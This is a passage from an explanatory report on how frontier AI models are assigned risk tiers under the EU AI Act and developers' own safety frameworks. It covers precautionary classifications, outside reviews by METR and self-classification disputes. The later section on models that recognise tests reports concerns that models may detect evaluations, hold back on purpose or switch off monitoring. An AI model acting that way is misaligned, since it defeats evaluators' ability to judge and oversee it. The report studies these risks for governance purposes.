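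The standard of proof is less certain to carry over. The General Court based it on two words, "exceptionally" and "manifestly". Article 52(2) contains only "exceptionally", and the Commission's non-binding guidelines add "manifestly". According to Schrepel, Biondi called the General Court's use of "exceptionally" unfortunate. If the Court of Justice based the standard on "manifestly" alone, an AI provider would have a better argument that Article 52 sets a lower standard.

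AI providers also have to present their arguments "with" the notification, so a court might refuse to consider evidence left out of it. But there is less reason to be strict with them than with ByteDance, which had years of user data when it filed, while the Commission was working to a deadline. An AI provider may have only forecasts, and the Commission has no deadline. The provider could argue that excluding later test results would require the unrealistic steps that the court ruled out. Until a judge accepts that argument, a provider would be wise to file everything it has, including a comparison with the strongest rival models.

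That comparison is harder to make for AI models than for browsers. Companies can argue about which users to count, as Zalando did, but they agree on what a user is, and server logs record the visits. A model's score depends on how evaluators test it, and better prompts might sharply raise its score on a hacking test. A low score is therefore weaker evidence than a low market share, such as Bing's in search. If courts followed the approach of the Zalando case, this uncertainty would count against the provider, because it ran the tests and could have run better ones.

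The difference between the two thresholds helps AI providers. A service with 125 million users is very likely to be an important gateway, because the number of users is a large part of what makes it one. Training compute is only an input, and a company can use it badly, so there are probably more real exceptions to the AI Act's presumption than to the DMA's. Judges who understood this might look more closely at how the Commission had treated a particular model. They would probably be less receptive to a challenge to the 10^25 FLOP threshold itself, given how much discretion they allowed lawmakers in the Amazon case.

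Some arguments are likely to fail under both laws. ByteDance argued that designation would impose high costs on a challenger and so defeat the purpose of the DMA. The Commission disregarded this because it did not relate to any of the three presumptions, and the General Court agreed. A small European AI developer that objected to the cost of the upper tier would probably fail too, because the cost of compliance has no bearing on whether its model is dangerous. Arguments that apply to almost every model would also be weak, just as ByteDance's evidence that people use several networks was. For instance, a provider would achieve little by pointing out that benchmarks are imperfect.

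The TikTok case also shows a possible problem with designation under the AI Act. The Commission refused to rely on TikTok's count of "registered" business users because registration was voluntary, had only started in 2022 and was available in only some countries. Instead, it counted accounts whose holders described themselves as businesses. Annex XIII of the AI Act presumes a high market impact at 10,000 *registered* business users, so officials would find it harder to use a broader count if an AI provider registered few of its customers.

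A court victory may also come too late to help an AI provider, because its model could be obsolete by then. The General Court took eight months to decide ByteDance's case even on a fast track, and the appeal was still pending more than two years later. ByteDance would benefit from winning even now, because TikTok is still in business.

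## How developers classify their own models

Developers also sort their models into tiers of their own, and they have announced many of those decisions. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. The frameworks are voluntary, and no authority has to approve the tiers developers assign under them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the frameworks served as a foundation for the AI Act and for state laws in California and New York.

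### From a named danger to a published tier

A framework starts by listing the dangers its developer will track. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals nobody intended) in settings where it could do irreversible damage. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also covers harmful manipulation.

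A developer's choice of which risks get thresholds can determine how a model is classified. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, although the company restricts what its models will do in that area. A model like Heron, whose only unusual strength is finding software flaws, could therefore reach a high tier at OpenAI but cross no threshold at Anthropic.

Next, the developer sets a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. Most thresholds are written as descriptions rather than test scores. OpenAI has two levels in each category, High and Critical. A model is High in biology if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It is Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. Anthropic uses nearly the same two thresholds,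 which it calls CB-1 and CB-2.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research relies more on numbers. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The company also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects a doubling in the normal rate of AI progress, and automation is a plausible cause. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Because yearly gains multiply, this squares the annual gain. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined gain of 9 times. At double the rate, the gain would be 9 × 9 = 81 times.

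Third, developers test the model, usually starting with automated question sets that take little effort to repeat during training. If the scores are high, they add slower tests, such as probing by specialists or trials in which people attempt a task with and without the model. They often test a version that has not been trained to refuse dangerous requests.

The fourth step is to allow for uncertainty. As in an EU rebuttal, poor prompts or missing tools can make a score too low. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Google DeepMind allows for such errors by setting an alert threshold below each of its Critical Capability Levels, the levels at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. In 2025, its Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, but Google judged that it had not reached the critical level.

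Company officials then decide the tier and apply the matching safeguards. OpenAI requires these safeguards before release for a High model, and during development as well for a Critical model. Anthropic now separates its own plans from the safeguards it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic's tiers therefore commit it to less than they did in 2023, when it promised to pause if it could not protect a model adequately.

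Finally, the developer publishes its reasoning, usually in a system card, a long document about a model's tests and safeguards that is released with the model. Anthropic also publishes periodic Risk Reports that cover its models as a group. The August 2026 *Risk Report* presents its case on misalignment as a series of numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. This format helps critics because they can challenge one claim at a time.

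### The three frameworks compared

These are the versions in force in December 2026:

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers | Four thresholds: known chemical or biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | High and Critical in each of three categories | Critical Capability Levels in each risk area |
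| What triggers an assessment | A Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analysis for a significantly more capable release or a significantly riskier internal model | Release of a frontier model, or a new agent or update that significantly raises capability | Regular testing of the strongest models, with alert thresholds below the critical levels |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | Google's internal governance bodies |
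| Internal appeal or outside review | Staff can report breaches; the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside review, which is compulsory in one case | A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them; outside testing is at the company's discretion | Outside parties take part "where required or appropriate" |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body separate from Anthropic's management that helps choose the company's directors. The Trust and the board must approve a Risk Report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risks other companies' models already pose. Outside review is compulsory when a Risk Report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information.

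Google DeepMind's framework has the least detail on who decides a model's risk tier. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April update, calls the framework's new governance section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment.

Under the AI Act, a provider contests its model's tier because it wants a lower one. Under these frameworks, a developer can change a classification it dislikes, so the people with a reason to object are employees and outsiders who think the tier is too low. Anthropic employees have a reporting channel they can use anonymously. Outsiders can only publish their criticism and have no right to a decision on it.

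### Two precautionary classifications

Precautionary classification means placing a model in a higher tier because tests cannot rule out that it belongs there. Anthropic did this in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the third of its "AI Safety Levels". At the time, these levels were sets of safeguards tied to capability thresholds. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

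Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the company's own testers to show that a model was far enough below the threshold. If they could not, the company had to act as though the model had crossed it.

One of the tests was a trial in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the Opus 4 system card, these were the average scores:

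| Participants' resources | Average score | Ratio to internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | 1 |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

Anthropic's threat modelling suggested that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk, while a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. Opus 4's ratio was 2.53, just below the 2.8 threshold, but the trial was small. If the true averages were at the favourable ends of their error ranges, the ratio would be 50 / 38, or about 1.3. At the unfavourable ends, it would be 76 / 12, or about 6.3, so the trial could not rule out a significant added risk.

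Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 had definitively crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for every earlier model. It added classifiers, separate models that screen questions and answers, to block help with such weapons. It also tightened security around the weights, for example by requiring two people to authorise access and limiting how fast data could leave its systems. Sonnet 4, the weaker model in the trial, stayed at ASL-2.

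OpenAI made a similar decision two months later, when it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry. The product could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for a user. OpenAI had tested the underlying model on questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, on finding errors in laboratory protocols, and on the practical know-how that laboratory workers rarely write down. After these tests, OpenAI stated that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and that the model might be below the High threshold.

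OpenAI treated the agent as High in biology partly for practical reasons. In June 2025 it had announced that its models were approaching that level and described the safeguards it was preparing. Much of that work was under way by the time the agent was ready. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitored its conversations and set up a process for suspending accounts. Old benchmark results were also less reassuring because the agent could search and combine many sources, and the benchmarks mostly measured what a model knew rather than how much work it could save someone.

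Both companies could tolerate placing a model in too high a tier. The safeguards annoyed some biologists with legitimate questions and cost money to run, but they did not stop either company from selling its product. Choosing the higher tier as a precaution is harder when it would delay a release for months or, as with an open-weight model, rule it out.

### How later models were classified

OpenAI had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High for cybersecurity. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, an unreleased model. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

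The company had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of test results and expert assessments. It paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also monitored the model for risky actions whenever it was used as an agent, including in training and testing. Unlike the decision on ChatGPT agent, this one interrupted the company's own research.

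The final classification followed within a month. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September, and InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in expert-led tests, the model found previously unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system and built working exploits for them. These results justified the precaution, which had given Astra stronger protection for four weeks than its confirmed tier would have required.

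Anthropic kept ASL-3 protections for its strongest models after Opus 4, and the difficult decisions were then about other thresholds. In February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). It still published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work, similar to one the higher tier would have required.

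In biology, the question became whether a model could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon, which would put it over the CB-2 threshold. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed it, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reached the same result "with some uncertainty". Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) kept that model below CB-2 because it had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold.

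The November 2026 tests of Mythos 5.2 show how much judgment these decisions involve. Teams had 16 hours to work with the model on scientific problems, one of which concerned bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Of the 16 people who worked on that problem, 13 said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' submissions without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no submission so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

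Anthropic again decided against CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes these results from the system card and agrees with the decision, but complains that Anthropic has never made clear what higher number would have crossed the threshold. The criticism is fair, since the 2025 trial had published cut-offs of 2.8 and 5, which at least let readers see how close the result was. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, also pointed to the company's dependence on labour-intensive tests.

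In the Mythos 5.2 system card, dated 9 November, Anthropic states that it does not consider the model to have met the company's AI research threshold, although the assessment is uncertain. The next day, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

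Mowshowitz rejects the first answer. A few days earlier METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The dispute is partly about what the tier applies to. The policy's phrase "observe or expect" covers a company's progress as well as a model's abilities, but the policy requires outside review of models that have crossed the threshold. If only the company has crossed it, the requirement may not yet apply.

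### Who has to prove what

In an EU rebuttal, the provider always has to show that its model belongs in the lower tier. A developer using its own framework decides what it has to prove, to whom and how convincingly, and it can change those requirements from one model to the next.

Anthropic's 2025 policy for classifying its own models resembled the EU rule, because doubt led to the higher tier. The current policy has no such default for chemical and biological weapons. It requires the company to discuss whether it believes a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic moved Opus 4 to a higher tier because it was uncertain, but kept Mythos 5 below CB-2 even though it was again uncertain.

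The change may have had little effect on safeguards. For models past CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and it was already applying "expanded" biological safeguards to Claude Fable 5, the generally available version of Mythos 5. The label matters less if a company adopts most of the higher tier's safeguards anyway, but outsiders still use it to judge what the company owes them, and a company can withdraw safeguards more quietly if no tier requires them.

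A self-imposed burden can also be stricter than the law. Nobody could have forced OpenAI to pause work on Astra in August 2026 based on preliminary results, and the Commission would have needed much longer to request and assess the same evidence. But the burden stays strict only if the company is willing to keep it that way under pressure from competitors and, in Anthropic's case, from future shareholders. Outside checks on these judgments are still developing.

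### Risk tiers inside the EU's upper tier

In the EU, self-classification has become part of legal compliance through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but Article 55(2) of the AI Act lets providers rely on a code of practice to show that they meet their duties for upper-tier models. The code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers of models in that tier.

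In the chapter, "systemic risk tiers" are levels of danger that the provider defines itself. They do not affect whether a model is in the EU's upper tier, so the provider of an upper-tier model still has all the upper-tier duties even if it places the model in the lowest of its own tiers for every danger. A signatory defines its tiers in its safety framework, which it must finalise within four weeks of notifying the Commission.

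Signatories must consider at least four of the Commission's examples of systemic risk: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each, the provider has to define tiers that

- rest on the model's capabilities, to which it may add other measures such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk;
- are measurable;
- include at least one tier that the model has not reached.

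The third requirement prevents a provider from using a scale that ends at its current model, since that scale would give no warning about the next one. For risks outside the four, a provider may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

The provider must also explain and justify how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. When it applies the tiers, it must include a safety margin to allow for improvements in the model after testing, tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability, and safeguards that people may get around.

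Suppose the Commission has designated Heron because of its skill at finding software flaws, and its developer has signed the chapter. The developer measures cyber capability by the share of a set of difficult hacking tasks that a model can complete. It defines a middle tier from 20 to 50 percent and a top tier above 50 percent. Heron completes 41 percent, so it appears to be in the middle tier. But outside testers raised the scores of the developer's earlier models by up to 8 points with better prompts, and new tools added another 5 after release. With those margins Heron's score becomes

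41 + 8 + 5 = 54 percent,

and the developer should treat it as a top-tier model.

Heron's developer then has to decide whether the risk is acceptable. Safeguards count in this decision, although they don't in a rebuttal. A company that ran Heron on its own servers could argue that its monitoring kept the risk low. But Heron's developer wants to publish the weights, so it cannot rely on monitoring and may have to conclude that an open release is unacceptable. Signatories have agreed to develop, release or use a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. Otherwise they must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model, and then reassess the risks.

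The developer could have avoided this result by starting the top tier at 60 percent. The code does not set the threshold, so the developer has to justify its choice. The AI Office receives the framework and a report on each model, and can ask why the developer chose 60 percent. If the justification is weak enough to breach Article 55, the Commission can fine the provider, whereas under a purely voluntary framework the only consequence would be embarrassment.

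Companies have responded by separating their legal documents from their voluntary ones. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that applies relevant parts of its Preparedness Framework to the EU code and to California's law on advanced AI. Anthropic assesses its models under both its Responsible Scaling Policy and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. This separation lets a company revise its voluntary policy without rewriting what it has told regulators, but the same model can then have two sets of tiers within one company.

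When the Commission published its list of signatories in August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and some smaller companies had signed the whole code. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta had refused to sign, and no major Chinese developer was on the list. Providers that have not signed must show by other means that they meet Article 55, and the Commission has warned that they may receive more requests for information.

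## How self-classification is checked

The AI Office can ask a developer to justify its risk tiers, but like almost anyone else who tries to check a classification, it gets most of its evidence from that developer. The developer may prefer the tier that costs less to comply with. Even if it reports its tests honestly, it may put a model in the wrong tier, because tests of dangerous abilities are unreliable in several known ways.

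### Commercial pressure

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) estimates a price of $70 to $78 for each of about 801 million new shares in the company's planned sale, which would raise between $56 billion and $63 billion. A classification that delayed an important model during the sale could be very expensive.

A developer's incentives don't always favour a low tier. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes AI that speeds up AI research as the core of Anthropic's business plan, while the company's safety policy treats it as a danger. Anthropic therefore has reason to impress investors with the acceleration but to describe it cautiously when assigning a tier.

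A developer that dislikes a result can also change the threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects that if a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, any leading developer would change the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. He also expects developers to respond to an obviously risky model even if it technically stayed below the threshold. If he is right, a company's judgment at the time matters more than its written tiers.

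### What a test score leaves out

A capability test measures only what the testers managed to get out of the model. Suppose a model solves a particular hacking task on 10 percent of its attempts. Testers who allow one attempt will usually record a failure, but an attacker who can try ten times has a

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65 percent

chance of at least one success. Better prompts, tools and further training can raise the figure again. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template for developers, therefore gives outside evaluators the most capable versions of a model, including versions with minimal safeguards and records of the model's reasoning.

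METR (2025) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 and reviewed the model's reasoning for signs that it was underperforming on purpose. METR also gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions, and the answers made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. The method is sensible, but it depends on the developer answering truthfully, and METR expected that extending it to more capable models would take considerable work.

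Scores can also be too high. When METR gave an AI agent a small set of real software tasks, the agent's code often passed all the automated tests but very rarely passed a manual review. A developer that relied on the automated score would have overestimated how useful the agent was.

Other tests are saturated, which means that models score too highly for the test to separate a strong model from a stronger one. If the threshold is above the test's hardest questions, a near-perfect score doesn't show whether the model has crossed it. One commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, and that Anthropic still rated the risk "low" but with noticeably less confidence. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models' abilities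 relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

Developers may then rely on their staff's opinions. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's decision about automated research in its February 2026 risk report rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Sixteen is a small sample. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all gave the same answer, as many as 17 percent of their colleagues could disagree, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

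METR (2026) judged in May that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could fully automate the work.

People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial METR ran in 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. They took 19 percent longer with the tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. Models have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the gap between belief and measurement is still a good reason to distrust surveys of how much AI helps. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks Anthropic to publish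 basic facts about a later staff survey, including the wording of the question and how long people spent answering.

Vague thresholds make self-classification harder to check, because two careful teams can agree on a model's test results but assign it different tiers. METR's template gives a more exact threshold for cyberattacks, which a model reaches when it can solve, with 50 percent reliability, challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Two teams testing the same model against this threshold should get similar answers. However, timed challenges may be a poor guide to real attacks, where the attacker does not know in advance that a solution exists.

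### Models that recognise a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* in December 2026. It reports that, in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

An alignment evaluation tests how a model chooses to behave, for example whether it would switch off its own monitoring to finish a task. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, that behaviour is weak evidence of what it will do in real use. How often a model recognises tests therefore matters most for tiers that depend on behaviour. Anthropic has one such tier, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. In its August risk report, it already listed the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than it believes.

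The figure matters less for biology and hacking tiers, which depend on what a model can do. A model cannot fake the ability to write a working exploit, so a high score is good evidence of a high tier whether or not the model recognised the test. A low score is weaker evidence of a low tier, because the model might have held back. AISI's figure is not evidence that Mythos 5.2 did so, since a model can consider that it might be in a test and still perform as well as it can.

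Evaluators also can't know from the 96 percent figure alone whether the model can tell tests from real use. To judge how worried to be, they also need to know how often it suspects a test in ordinary conversations. If that rate were 90 percent, the suspicion would reveal almost nothing about which conversations were tests. If it were 5 percent, the suspicion would be about 19 times as common in tests, and the model could reliably behave differently in them.

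They can partly work around the problem by training the model to do its best on a task, or by comparing its test results with its performance in the company's daily work. But these methods may become harder to apply. *Loss of Oversight*, an AISI report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, examines how AI systems may become harder to audit before release and to monitor afterwards. It draws on a literature review, internal analysis and 25 expert interviews.

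### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

A 2026 dispute over Anthropic's automated-research threshold involved saturated tests, a loosely worded standard and commercial secrets. The company counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate.

Zinner explains that the policy also requires that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and that a continuation of the trend seem likely to bring still more acceleration. Anthropic compares its pace with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without significant help from AI, which it can look up, and with the progress it would now expect without such help, which it has to guess.

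Anthropic published its second risk report, covering February to July, on 14 August. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production systems. It also said that AI had significantly sped up its research, but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled.

The version that METR read in private was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". In 2025, Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 in the higher tier because it could not rule that tier out. If it had taken the same approach in August, that plausibility might have been enough to count the threshold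 as met.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which it called an early warning. METR calculated from the private report's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

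METR objected that Anthropic's public wording understated the acceleration and concealed how close the decision had been. It did not claim that Anthropic had put itself in the wrong tier. As Zinner notes, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by July.

**METR's own assessment.** The review was part of a larger investigation, which METR published the same day. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the evaluators worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with a combined workload of roughly 2.5 full-time jobs. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They had scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models.

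Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They compared how fast the score rose after October 2025 with how fast it had risen from March 2024 until then:

| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
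| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment, using all its evidence | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so it makes the estimate look more certain than it is. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow for Anthropic, which would exaggerate the change. Both problems matter for a threshold set at exactly two.

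METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it. The main estimate was that Anthropic was making 0.9 years of extra progress each year, so AI would be responsible for about 0.7 years of that. But one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. In informal polls, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, since someone who works much faster may still have to wait for a training run to finish.

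Readers cannot check METR's overall judgment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help other AI developers accelerate. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

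Publishing a recipe for faster AI research would spread the risk that the threshold is meant to detect. This justifies keeping the evidence from the public and from competitors, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold it from a regulator or a second evaluator who agreed to keep it confidential.

**November.** Anthropic's statements to investors changed twice in about two weeks. Zinner traces the changes through the filings for its share sale:

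- On 26 October, the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On 2 November, it admitted that this had already occurred in the past. It also said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and not on what it had observed from current ones.

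Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The decision first appeared in a securities filing, perhaps because a company can be liable to investors for misleading statements there. A voluntary risk report carries less legal risk.

Relying on expectations makes sense for this threshold. Benchmark trends appear only after the research that produced them, so a company that waited for proof would apply its safeguards late. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

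Outsiders can examine past scores more easily than forecasts, and Anthropic redacted its forecasts. The public therefore knows the company's decision but very little of the reasoning behind it. The filing does not specify which future models the company had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

METR had no power to make this decision, and it is hard to know how much its work influenced the decision. Anthropic issued its warning on 2 November, before METR had published anything, though METR's evaluators had by then spent eleven weeks in the company. Opinion within METR also varied. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who had read the report and Anthropic's policy and thought the threshold had already been crossed.

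### Who can check a classification

| Check | Access | Can it change the tier? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Whatever the developer allows, from one report to internal data and staff | No, but they can publish a disagreement if their terms permit it |
| Internal sign-off | Everything the company has | Yes |
| Government testing | In the UK, what developers share; in the EU, what the Commission demands | The UK cannot; the Commission can change a model's legal tier |
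| Whistleblowers | What they have seen at work | No, but they can prompt the company or a regulator to look again |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Not yet clear | Only if the company agrees to follow their findings |

**Outside evaluators** work on terms that vary widely, even when the same organisation reviews the same company. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication of the review but did not, and it redacted nothing. In the November assessment, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so.

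Evaluators also depend on companies' goodwill. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November work beyond free use of its models, but acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. These disclosures are good, but they also show how small the pool of qualified people is.

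**Internal sign-off** has the best access and is the only check that can directly change a company's own tier, but it is also the least independent. McCandlish, a co-founder, shares the final decision with the chief executive. According to the November filing, a company owned by the co-founders will have 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters after the share sale. To balance this, the Long-Term Benefit Trust will elect a majority of the directors, although Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust.

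Insiders can also miss problems for a long time. In its August risk report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier. The gap led the company to revise its past assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. An outsider would have had almost no chance of finding the gap sooner.

**Government testing** in Britain is cooperative. According to a UK government factsheet, AISI independently tests models before and after release, and developers use the findings to strengthen their safeguards. AISI can embarrass a company, as the 96 percent figure might have, but it does not decide any company's tiers. The European Commission can demand access to a model and designate it under the AI Act, but it does not rewrite a company's own framework.

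**Whistleblowers** may know things that no evaluator is allowed to publish, such as a redacted forecast or an argument between the people who approved a model. The EU's AI Office has a tool for receiving their reports, and Anthropic's staff can use an anonymous internal channel. But an employee usually sees only part of the evidence, may own shares in the company, and must be worried enough to risk their career. Whistleblowing works better for exposing a hidden test result than for resolving an honest disagreement about an ambiguous one.

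Outside auditors are the newest check. On 29 September 2026, companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December.

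Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that, on 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may be hired before anyone has settled what they should check. An audit of controls would show whether a company ran the tests it promised and whether the right people approved the result. That would be useful, but a company can follow its procedure and still misjudge a model. The value of the audits will depend largely on whether auditors can repeat tests, see unredacted evidence and publish their disagreements.

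### Whether to rely on self-declarations

The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, the three civil society groups behind the November 2026 open letter to EU leaders, want the EU to verify providers' compute figures and test results instead of relying on self-declarations. According to Uuk's summary of the letter, they also want the Commission to follow up its information requests, where necessary, with stronger powers such as evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

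The letter's argument is strongest for companies near a threshold, where small choices in counting or testing can decide the tier. The dispute over Anthropic's research threshold also supports it. Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access and wrote candidly in private, but the account made public in August was still more reassuring than the private report justified. A company that cooperated less could have kept the difference hidden.

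Self-assessment still has advantages, because the developer knows its model best and can act much faster than an outsider. OpenAI reached its precautionary decision on Astra after a few days of results and immediately paused part of its research. METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to study one threshold, even with the company's help. If an outside body had to classify every model, dangerous models might spend longer without the right safeguards, and the few people able to do the work would soon have a long queue.

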